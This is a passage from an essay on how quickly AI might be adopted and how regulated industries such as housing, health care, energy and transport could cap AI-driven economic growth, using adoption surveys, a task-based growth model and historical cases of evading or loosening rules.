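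| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The fall in adoption lags in recent decades is probably smaller than it looks. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell in a laboratory but 4G from its commercial launch, which leaves out 4G's years of development. Their data also end in 2023, so they can't show a lag of more than 14 years for a technology invented in 2009, and they leave out any 2009 invention that countries take up later. Still, Comin and Hobijn found the same downward trend before and after 1950, so these problems can't explain the whole fall.

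These lags also differ from David's forty years because they run from invention to a technology's arrival in a country, and they average over poor countries as well as rich ones. Comin and Hobijn found that the United States and Britain adopted technologies much sooner than the rest of the world. But a technology can arrive long before it is widely used. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

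The fastest technologies in the table relied heavily on existing equipment. The internet, for example, could run over telephone lines. AI chatbots have the same advantage because most people already own a phone or a computer, but a new kind of reactor or steelworks does not.

### How much people use AI now

Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists behind that survey, now publish quarterly figures. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* reports that 61.8 per cent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's results for working hours. The longest-running figures for firms come from the US Census Bureau,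 and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts them up to early October 2026.

| What the survey counts | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% (3rd quarter 2024) | 61.8% (2nd quarter 2026) |
| Workers who used it for work last week | 28.2% (3rd quarter 2024) | 39.2% (2nd quarter 2026) |
| Firms that used any AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) |
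| Working hours with help from generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (2nd quarter 2026) |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (2nd quarter 2026) |

The share of people is highest because it counts anyone who uses AI at all, even if only outside work. The share of hours is lowest because it also depends on how much people use it. Dividing 6.3 by 39.2 suggests that people who used AI for work in a given week used it for about 16 per cent of their working hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. These figures are rough because workers choose from ranges such as "more than 4 hours per day", and the economists take the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals consistent with the answers, as Bick and colleagues explain.

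The share of firms using AI is low mainly because the Census Bureau gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. If a town has one firm of 91 people and nine firms of one person, and only the large firm uses AI, 10 per cent of firms have adopted it but 91 per cent of workers work for a firm that uses it. Larger American firms are in fact more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, averaged over six surveys up to early October, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50.

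Estimates of AI adoption are much higher when firms are weighted by size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys and put adoption at about 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025. But in a survey of executives, which Allen also used in a note for the Federal Reserve (2026), about 78 per cent of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the figure was around 10 per cent. When it asked about any business function instead, the figure jumped to about 18 per cent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Since October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which could confuse some respondents.

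AI use is widespread but light. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) found that generative AI is used by at least a fifth of workers in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but by at least half of workers in fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks. The paper also found that measures of how well AI suits the work explain only about half of the variation in use between workers, and that some people use AI for far more tasks than others who do similar work.

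*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected a modest productivity gain over the next three years, averaging 1.4 per cent.

The share of working hours assisted by generative AI is now roughly the same as the share of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1900. Motors took about 19 years to go from under 5 per cent of factory power to half. The AI-assisted share of working hours has been growing by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate it would reach half in about eight years, or about ten if growth slows in the usual S-shaped way. This estimate rests on less than two years of data, and an hour with some AI help may not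 change much. Still, on this estimate AI could spread about twice as fast as electric motors did, even before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### AI that does the whole job

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and colleagues who forecast rapid AI progress. The paper argues that organisations can fit AI in more easily than earlier technologies because it is so general and in some ways so similar to a person. For example, a lawyer can consult AI much as they would an assistant.

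The argument gets stronger as AI takes over more of each job. Someone who uses AI to draft reports has to learn what to ask for and how to check the result. An employer who hands over the whole job can treat the AI more like an outside contractor, and fewer staff need retraining. Passengers in driverless taxis, for example, already need to learn almost nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI would have to learn it separately in each place. They add that driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could expand their use on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from AI needing far more experience than a person does. A future AI might not need so much. New employees also pick up this unwritten knowledge,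 usually within months. If AI learned as efficiently as they do, unwritten knowledge would not delay it for decades.

Current surveys can't settle this, because they mostly record AI helping people with parts of their jobs. The reply seems strong for office work, where inputs and outputs are already digital, but it is weaker for many of the things a superintelligence might discover. An AI could plan how to convert a steelworks to a new process, but someone would still have to build the new furnaces. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they need robots or refitted factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

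Replacing whole jobs also gives people more reason to resist. A driver may welcome software that prevents crashes but support the campaign in Boston to require a human in every driverless car. An organisation could avoid retraining its staff by replacing them, but it might face a strike.

### New firms in place of slow ones

If old firms are slow to change, new firms built around AI from the start could take their customers. Electrification provides some evidence for this. The gains were largest in new plants, and Damron found that what established manufacturers already owned held them back. Yotzov and colleagues also found that younger firms use AI more. The smallest American firms use it less than the largest, but this is weak evidence about age, since many small firms are old.

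New firms still need time to grow. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of a market, and the ratio of their sales to the old firms' sales doubles every two years. They would need about 13 years to win half the market, or just under seven if the ratio doubled every year. Doubling every year is very fast for firms that have to hire staff and build premises, but an AI company selling a service online might manage it. Old firms may also adopt new technology faster once they start losing customers, so new firms could change an industry without replacing most of the old ones.

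In some industries the law keeps new firms out. In most American states only lawyers may own a law firm, and people without a licence may not practise law. A company whose AI gave excellent legal advice could sell it to law firms but might not be able to compete with them. Arizona dropped its ownership rule in 2021. About two thirds of states also require official permission to build certain health facilities, and existing hospitals can often object, so they have less reason to fear more efficient rivals.

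However, licensed industries are not slow to take up AI as a tool. Kent Applied's chart shows 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses using it in early October 2026, slightly above the 24.6 per cent for all firms. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates* reports rates of about 30 per cent in finance and 33 per cent in professional services, well above the average of 18 per cent at the time. The surveys count any business use, so they include a clinic that only uses AI to write letters. Licensing seems to do little to stop existing firms from buying AI, and mainly protects them from competitors that would force them to reorganise around it.

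### Professionals who don't wait for permission

The AI Futures Project also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. Doctors started using chatbots on their own while hospitals were still considering sepsis software. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Alexander, a doctor, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI whether they have missed anything.

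National surveys are consistent with a good deal of informal use, but they do not establish it. FindKnowDo reports that 63 per cent of finance workers use generative AI at work, about twice the share of finance firms that say they use AI. Such a gap would appear even if nobody broke a rule, because large firms employ most of the workers but each counts as only one firm. In the executive survey, about 54 per cent of the workforce was employed by firms that had adopted language models, while about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Most users could therefore be working at firms that approve of it.

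Informal use also tends to be limited. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion but can't reorganise the wards or buy a scanner alone. Gallup has found that employees use AI more where managers support it and the organisation has built it into its work. Enthusiastic staff may account for some of this by persuading their managers to support AI, but the finding fits the low share of working hours spent using it. Professionals can easily adopt a discovery without permission if it comes as advice or software, but a drug still needs trials and approvals.

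The boldest users matter most where they can affect everyone else. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, know them well and have strong reasons to use them for research. Slow adoption by hospitals would not delay that research. But if AI companies adopt AI quickly and most other organisations don't, discoveries will accumulate faster than they are put to use.

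## How far would restricted industries hold back the whole economy?

Restricted industries could cap the growth that superintelligence brings, though the cap may be high. In a standard economic model, if rules kept AI out of a fifth of all work and AI did the rest in unlimited amounts, output could rise to between 5 and 25 times its old level. Reaching even the lower figure would take growth of 17 per cent a year for ten years, or about 3 per cent a year, close to the modern rate, for fifty years. Nobody knows how heavily the economy depends on the restricted work, and the range would be much lower if it depends on that work more than the model assumes.

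### Industries that wait for permission

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado asked whether AI could transform daily life and still do little for productivity, as he believes the internet did. He examined the economy industry by industry, because only large industries can change overall productivity much.

Dourado argues that housing in big cities is expensive mainly because of land-use rules, which are decided in local politics. A company that wants to build a solar farm, a power line or a mine faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, he points out that the US government had opposed cutting even one crew member from freight trains. In health care, he cites a report that the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. He expects AI to help design turbines and find new battery chemistries, but he doubts it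 can win a planning dispute.

Dourado is sure AI will disrupt one industry, media, where nobody needs a permit to publish. But media is perhaps 2 per cent of world GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year), and people already have far more to watch than they have time for. He admits to a poor record as a forecaster. As a teenager he decided that online video would never work. But he says he would have been right to predict that it would never contribute much to economic growth.

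Dourado's four industries, health care, housing, energy and transport, make up somewhat under half of American GDP, and the first two together make up about a third. He says little about the rest of the economy, which includes most shops, factories, banks and offices. He also blames most of the rise in trial costs on dysfunction in the drug industry, which a change in the law might not fix. And some of the rules he lists can change, as the 2025 order to repeal the American ban on supersonic flight shows.

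### How slow industries come to dominate spending

*The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk, was about whether AI that could do most or all of the work people do would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as in the past century for at least a decade. Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, gave this a 65 per cent chance. Matt Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave it 10 to 20 per cent.

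Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Some are physical, such as the time crops take to grow. Many are social. A builder needs planning permission, a carmaker usually has to sell through dealers, and accountants, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. He doesn't think any one bottleneck would prevent very fast growth, but he thinks together they probably would.

Clancy accepts that some industries would face no such obstacles and might advance enormously. But unless people wanted vastly more of what those industries made, their products would become cheap and would make up little of GDP. People would spend most of their money on whatever had not improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming, for example, takes a far smaller share of spending than it did when people ploughed and harvested by hand.

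The same may be happening to computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously.

Besiroglu replied that high prices attract investment, so if construction becomes the bottleneck, investors will pay for research into automating it. Clancy answered that this has always been true, yet American growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year for more than a century, through electrification, modern chemistry and the computer. Besiroglu argues that growth stayed steady because earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required expensive changes around them, whereas AI might take over many tasks at once.

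Besiroglu's argument is good for tasks that are merely difficult, but it is weaker where the obstacle is a rule, because builders with better construction robots would still need permission to build. Clancy's historical evidence is also limited, because none of the earlier machines it covers could do research.

### A ceiling on output

A model in Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, makes it possible to put numbers on the disagreement. Output in the model comes from a very large number of tasks:

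Y = A × (average of xᵖ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with the power p equal to ρ

Here Y is output, A is general productivity, and x is the input of workers and machines each task gets. ρ (rho) describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is below zero, the tasks are complements, like flour and ovens in a bakery, where extra flour helps a little but can't replace the ovens.

At the start every task gets the same input, I, so output is A × I. AI then supplies unlimited input to every task except a share f, which stays closed to it. When ρ is below zero, an unlimited input raised to the power ρ is zero, so the open tasks add nothing to the average, which becomes f × I^ρ. Output is then A × I × f^(1/ρ). It has risen by a factor of f^(1/ρ), and better AI cannot raise it further.

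That assumes the closed tasks get no extra input. If all the people and machines that AI replaces move into the closed tasks, each closed task gets I/f instead of I. Output then rises by a further factor of 1/f, for a total factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Erdil and Besiroglu use f for tasks that AI cannot cheaply automate. Treating f as the share of tasks closed to AI by rule applies their model to a different question, but the step is fairly small, since they mention that a ban on unsupervised AI in hospitals or courtrooms would create an artificial bottleneck. They derive only the formula for inputs that move freely. Jones and Tonetti derive the formula for fixed inputs and show that, in that case, f can be measured as the closed tasks' share of spending before AI arrives.

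The table shows how many times its old level output could reach.

| Share of tasks closed (f) | ρ = −1, inputs fixed | ρ = −1, inputs move | ρ = −2, inputs fixed | ρ = −2, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 | 32 |

In the debate, Besiroglu said that output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if AI could not do a quarter of all tasks. With ρ = −1, output in the model rises 16-fold if inputs move freely, but only 4-fold if they don't. Clancy illustrated his side with a more extreme case, in which research needs every task in fixed proportions. Automating half the tasks then doubles the speed of research if the displaced researchers move to the other half, but doesn't speed it up at all if they don't.

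The model implies larger gains from AI than Dourado expects. If his four industries make up 45 per cent of the economy and stay completely closed to AI, then with ρ = −1 output could still rise to 2.2 times its current level if inputs are fixed, or 4.9 times if they can move freely between industries. By contrast, AI that transformed only media would raise output by about 2 per cent. His prediction of continued stagnation therefore depends more on AI having little effect in the unrestricted industries than on the four restricted ones.

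### Can people move into the restricted work?

How far a restricted industry holds back the economy depends on what the rule restricts. If only licensed humans may give legal advice, people whom AI has displaced from other jobs can train as lawyers, and the supply of advice will grow. But if a city allows only a thousand new homes a year, extra builders won't raise that number. Most cases fall between these two. Even when people can move into a restricted profession, retraining takes years, and a profession that controls its own licences may not welcome many new applicants.

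AI may also help with work it isn't allowed to take over. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that either a person or a machine does each task, when the two often work together. A law might require a human surgeon but let AI plan the operation and watch for complications. If such help made people twice as productive in all the closed tasks, every figure in the table would double.

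In the model, closed tasks stay closed permanently, like those in an industry under a veto. A fixed delay would only postpone the gains. A planning rule that caps the number of homes could therefore eventually hold the economy back more than a long approval process for drugs, provided that the process could handle as many drugs as researchers discovered.

### From a ceiling to a growth rate

A tenfold rise in output is explosive or unremarkable depending on how long it takes.

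| Rise in output | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | Yearly growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% | 2% |
| 5 times | 17% | 6% |
| 10 times | 26% | 8% |
| 25 times | 38% | 11% |
| 100 times | 58% | 17% |

Explosive growth means 30 per cent a year or more, which would multiply output almost 14 times in ten years. With ρ = −1, a decade of such growth is possible only if less than about 7 per cent of tasks are closed, or 27 per cent if inputs move freely. With ρ = −2, the limits are about half of 1 per cent and 17 per cent. Completely closing Dourado's four industries would rule out a decade of explosive growth in all four cases, but growth could still be several times faster than today's.

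Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) similarly concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of the economy's "weak links", the essential tasks that hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts this reasoning but expects AI itself to keep improving very quickly.

Growth would slow as the economy approached the ceiling. Suppose half the economy is closed, ρ is −1, inputs do not move between the two halves, and AI raises output in the open half by 50 per cent every year. Total output grows by 20 per cent in the first year, by 4 per cent in the sixth and by less than 1 per cent in the tenth. By then the open half's output is so cheap that it accounts for less than 2 per cent of spending. A country could therefore have a few years of rapid growth before its restrictions made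 much difference, and observers might wrongly conclude during those years that the restrictions would never matter much.

After that, growth depends on how fast the closed tasks improve by themselves. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which AI never automates 5 per cent of tasks. With ρ at about −2.3, unlimited automation of the rest raises output to 3.6 times its initial level, before counting any gain from workers moving to the remaining tasks. Growth then gradually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

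The ceiling also assumes unlimited AI, but a shortage of computer chips could limit growth before the rules did. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-level AI workers, fewer than the American labour force. They also point out that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even if no task were closed to AI. They concede that the rise could take so many years that growth never became explosive, which is more likely if organisations take decades to reorganise.

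People who accept that bottlenecks exist still disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. It predicts at least 30 per cent by then, because it expects automation to come sooner than they assume. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, which continues past trends, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075.

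### Fast progress with slower growth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, answers arguments about bottlenecks by pointing out that overall progress is an average across fields. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, the world could still make a century's worth of progress in a decade if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced far enough.

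This can be true even if restricted industries hold output down, because progress in knowledge and growth in output are different quantities. A new building method adds to knowledge even if a planning rule stops anyone from building with it.

Industries that stand still can reduce growth in total output more than they reduce average progress across industries. Suppose half of all industries make a century's worth of progress in a decade and the other half make none. The average is fifty years of progress, five times the normal pace. If a normal century means growth of 2 per cent a year, productivity in the advancing half rises about sevenfold. But with ρ = −1 and fixed inputs, total output rises to only 1.8 times its starting level. That is about 6 per cent a year, or about three times the normal pace.

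The gap is small when only a few industries fail to progress. If nine tenths of industries make a century's worth of progress and the rest make none, the average is ninety years' worth, and output grows by 16 per cent a year, about eight times the normal pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply therefore works well against the claim that one or two slow fields could hold everything back, but less well against Dourado's argument, in which restricted industries make up nearly half the economy.

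MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect robots to raise output directly, by eventually building factories that make more robots. Industry could then keep doubling without waiting for human workers. But factories need land, mines and power lines, which Dourado says take years of permits and lawsuits.

Slow growth in measured output might also hide large benefits. Coey (2025) gives the example of an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where only the code gets easier to produce. Growth may stagnate as houses take up more and more of spending, but people have as many houses as before and far more code. How much better off they are depends on how much they value the extra code, and someone who can't afford a home may not value it much.

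### How much of the economy is closed?

Nobody has measured f, though the restricted industries' share of spending is a rough guide. That share counts a hospital's billing department as closed along with its surgeons, and it leaves out work that stays human by choice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas, who keep their jobs even though machines can already pour coffee. As people's incomes rise, they may spend a larger share of them on human service, even where no law requires it.

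A small industry can greatly limit the whole economy if other industries can't do without it. Americans spend only about 2 per cent of GDP on electricity. If electricity were the only closed industry and its supply could not grow, the model would cap output at about 50 times its old level with ρ = −1, and at about 7 times with ρ = −2. The fixed supply would affect data centres early because they need so much power.

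The differences between estimates of ρ matter even more. Erdil and Besiroglu use research on how easily American firms replace workers with machines, which suggests a value between −1.2 and −0.14. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti assumed the equivalent of −1. By March they had changed it to about −2.3, citing a review of the research with a lower average estimate. They argue that even such estimates overstate how well tasks replace one another, because the estimates partly reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines.

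With half of all tasks closed and inputs fixed, output could rise to about 140 times its original level if ρ is −0.14, but only by about a third if ρ is −2.3. The larger figure is unrealistic because it depends on unlimited AI. Still, economists using the same kind of model could reach opposite conclusions by choosing different values of ρ that published research supports. Most of that research concerns workers and machines, so it provides little evidence on whether a family would accept cheaper entertainment in place of a bigger home.

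AI might also create substitutes for restricted goods, which would raise the ceiling. Coey expects researchers to concentrate on bottlenecks because inventions there would be worth most. Someone who can't afford to live in a city with strict building limits might live elsewhere if remote work became nearly as good as being there. Dourado himself says replacing an operation with a few pills is one of the best ways to make medicine more productive. But a substitute helps only if people are allowed to use it, and the pills would need trials and approval like any other new medicine.

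## Could the limits be bypassed or removed?

Some social limits would probably give way within a few years of superintelligence, mainly those on energy, factories and weapons, because a country that kept them would fall behind its rivals. Limits on housing, food and medicine could last much longer, because keeping them makes a country poorer or less healthy but rarely less secure.

A limit is removed by lawful consent when a legislature, regulator or court changes the rule. People can also evade a rule that still stands, for example by flying abroad for a treatment, and a government can override objectors by force. All three routes put the technology to use, but evidence that smugglers can get around a ban doesn't show that voters will repeal it.

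### Is the prize too big to refuse?

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They accept that rules on AI have become easier to enforce, because the best systems need huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide, and that a frightening accident could make people want such rules. But AI that could do most human work might multiply output many times over and give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. They therefore expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, where governments cooperate imperfectly and the weapons have still spread, rather than the much more restrictive regulation of nuclear energy.

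Enforcement would also get harder over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from image recognition that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 180 to 10,000 over ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. A rule against large training runs would have to cover smaller and smaller ones, and would eventually require close surveillance of ordinary computers.

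All of this concerns rules on AI itself, and only part of it applies to what AI discovers. The total benefit may be just as large, but it is split among thousands of separate decisions about a drug, a crop or a power line. Approving an arthritis pill won't multiply economic output or win a war, so no single decision comes under the same pressure. Some discoveries are also harder to use in secret than others. A chemist can make a banned drug in a small laboratory, but nobody can secretly build a power station or ten thousand homes.

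Still, the pressure to remove the limits would grow as discoveries piled up. In the model of restricted industries, with ρ at −1 and inputs fixed, a country that had closed a fifth of its tasks to AI would see its output level off at 5 times the old level. It could then double that output by opening half of the closed tasks. Hardly any reform today promises so much. Voters might change a planning rule to double their income even if they wouldn't bother for an extra 1 per cent.

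Large benefits haven't always been enough to get a technology deployed. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, though high costs were part of the reason. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that hardly any earlier technology could have raised output tenfold, so history offers few fair comparisons. That weakens the nuclear precedent, but it also leaves little direct evidence that very large benefits would overcome refusal.

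### Britain's ban on exporting machines

The closest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu find is the Industrial Revolution, when Britain forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export important machines. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, people frequently smuggled out machines and blueprints, and workers left anyway. Samuel Slater, who had learned his trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the machinery in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and ended the restrictions on machinery in 1843.

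This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about refusal to adopt one, because Britain was already using the machines and foreigners were eager to use them.

The Luddites are a better comparison for refusal. They were English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811 because they feared for their wages and trade. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The machines stayed in use, but only because the government used force against people who mostly couldn't vote. A modern democracy would find it much harder to use force against homeowners or nurses who refused a new technology.

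Governments still try to keep technology at home. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order is easier to enforce than Britain's ban, since the company can stop answering requests from abroad. But it can't contain everything the models discover, because once a company describes a new drug in a patent, chemists anywhere can read how to make it.

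### When users break the rule themselves

Evasion works best when the person who breaks the rule also gets the benefit. In the late 1990s, Brazilian courts blocked the planting of genetically modified soya, but farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina because the crop made weeds cheaper to control. By 2003 they were growing so much of it that the government legalised the sale of the harvest, and a permanent law followed in 2005. In India, officials found thousands of hectares of unapproved insect-resistant cotton in Gujarat in 2001, and within months the government approved the country's first genetically modified cotton.

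Both countries legalized the crops after farmers had planted them illegally, partly because the alternative was to burn what thousands of farmers had grown. Golden Rice never had this advantage, because the benefit goes to the children who eat it and farmers have little reason to break the law to grow it.

Patients can get unapproved drugs by importing them, but they can't easily find out whether the drugs work. In the 1980s, Americans with AIDS formed buyers' clubs to import drugs the FDA had not approved, and in 1988 the agency said it would tolerate small imports for personal use. If a superintelligence produced thousands of promising molecules, patients might have to guess which ones to buy.

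### Do rival states force one another to loosen?

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, expects competition between countries to be the main pressure against these limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he agrees that rich countries impose costly restrictions on building homes, factories and power plants, and notes that such restrictions have raised house prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But he expects some governments to allow the building, which could bring them enormous profits and perhaps military dominance. Countries that had held back would then be under strong pressure to follow.

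Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent. The first economy will be about three times the size of the second after five years and ten times its size after ten. A government that ignored this gap would be trusting a much stronger country never to threaten it.

History suggests such pressure can work, but not reliably or quickly. Japan ended two centuries of near-isolation after American warships arrived in 1853. By 1872 it had a railway between Tokyo and Yokohama. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends of the samurai, the old warrior class, with bonds. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and the new conscript army defeated them.

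China faced the same threat and had lost two wars to Western powers by 1860. Yet when British merchants opened a short railway near Shanghai in 1876 without proper permission, Chinese officials bought it and had it torn up the following year. China started building railways on a large scale only after Japan defeated it in 1895. A modern government has better information about its rivals than China's did, but its ministers may be just as unwilling to upset powerful groups at home.

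Rivalry between countries also puts pressure on only some of the limits. It gives governments a reason to permit power stations, chip factories and robots, in addition to the exemptions that armed forces already have, but much less reason to approve a new rice or let an AI practise law. Small countries with friendly neighbours may feel hardly any pressure. Austria, for example, has gone without nuclear power since 1978 with no obvious harm to its security.

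Rivals could also agree to hold back. Shulman thinks fear of falling behind makes such agreements harder to reach, but he notes that no state would want AI to take power from humans. Agreement is therefore more likely on the most dangerous uses than on ordinary ones.

### Zones where governments waive the rules

A government could waive its rules in selected areas without changing them everywhere. AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in 2025, has one ending in which the United States and China race to build weapons. In 2028 both countries create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, waive regulations there and let AI direct the work. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

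Kokotajlo and colleagues think an economy of robots could double in about a year without outside help. One of their comparisons is a modern car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a factory depends on outside mines, power and parts, so its output is only a rough guide to how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

Even in this scenario, some limits remain. New medicines arrive every week but still go through the FDA, which moves faster than ever before but still at an "excruciatingly slow" speed. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo similarly said that if people kept AI under control, he could imagine most lives staying largely the same while robot factories in nearby zones made everything people needed.

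A small zone could still have a large effect on the world economy. Shulman's example is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai partly by offering businesses favourable rules. He thinks the country would permit rapid construction if that could raise its income a hundredfold. It produces about 0.5 per cent of world output, so a hundredfold increase would raise world output by about 50 per cent if the rest of the world did not grow.

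That assumes the zone could find customers for so much more output. Rich countries would import its machines, chips and solar panels, but they would still need permits to install many of them. The zone also couldn't supply cheap flats in San Francisco. It would avoid limits on making things, but not the limits on using them where its customers live.

Shenzhen is the best real example of a zone that worked. In 1980, when it was a small town surrounded by farmland, China's government chose it to try out market rules and foreign investment. It now has more than 17 million people. In 1984 the government opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investment, so the experiment also helped loosen rules elsewhere. But because the national government supported the zone throughout, and foreign investors brought in technology already in use abroad, Shenzhen is better evidence for lawful reform than for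 evasion.

AI companies have made more modest requests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted the United States to create "AI Economic Zones", similar to Britain's planned AI growth zones. These plans were mainly meant to speed up construction of data centres and power supplies, and they wouldn't exempt discoveries made in those data centres from other rules.

Governments could also use zones to contain new technology. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States, China and other countries would restrict AI-driven growth to zones that all of them could monitor. One reason is that small differences in growth rates soon become dangerous. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and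 the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in a decade. Another reason is that nobody outside the zones would have to live beside a gigantic factory, which could make the growth easier for voters to accept.

### What medical havens have delivered

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses choose which country's regulations to follow, or propose their own. It has attracted companies that want to sell experimental treatments. One offered a gene therapy, meant to build muscle, for about $25,000, but no large trial has shown that it works.

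Próspera's legal position also shows how fragile a haven can be. Honduras's congress repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and its supreme court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. The zone kept operating and sought almost $11 billion from Honduras through international arbitration. A drug company planning a ten-year programme would worry about investing in a zone that the country's government wanted to close.

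Montana has a firmer legal basis because its elected legislature made the rules. A 2023 law opened experimental drugs to patients who weren't dying, and a 2025 law allowed licensed clinics to sell drugs that had passed only phase 1 trials. Most drugs that pass phase 1 fail later, so many patients would be paying for something that didn't work. Federal law still applies, and no company has to supply its drug. A company that hopes for FDA approval may well decline, since a death at a Montana clinic could damage its application.

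Since 2014, looser rules across Japan have let companies sell some cell and gene therapies after small trials, provided they collect more evidence afterwards. In 2015, Japan approved a patch of muscle cells for failing hearts after a trial with seven patients. The maker withdrew it in 2024 after follow-up failed to show a benefit. Patients received the treatment years earlier than they otherwise would have, but it probably didn't help them.

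Companies can also run trials in a permissive country and use the results at home. Australia attracts them because it approves early trials quickly. But the home regulator decides whether the results count. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, because its main trial had taken place only in China.

These results are poor partly because of the treatments the havens offered. Few people will fly to Honduras for a muscle treatment of uncertain value. If a clinic there could reliably cure a common cancer, many patients would come, and voters at home would soon know someone who had returned healthy. Havens would matter most for treatments with large benefits that anyone could see quickly. They would matter much less for a drug that slightly lowers the risk of a stroke over twenty years, because only a long trial can show whether it works.

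### Why regulators copy one another

Regulatory havens are less common than one would expect given competition between countries. In the 2020 post *The World Forager Elite* on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked how over-regulation in one country could hold back a technology everywhere if dozens of countries compete.

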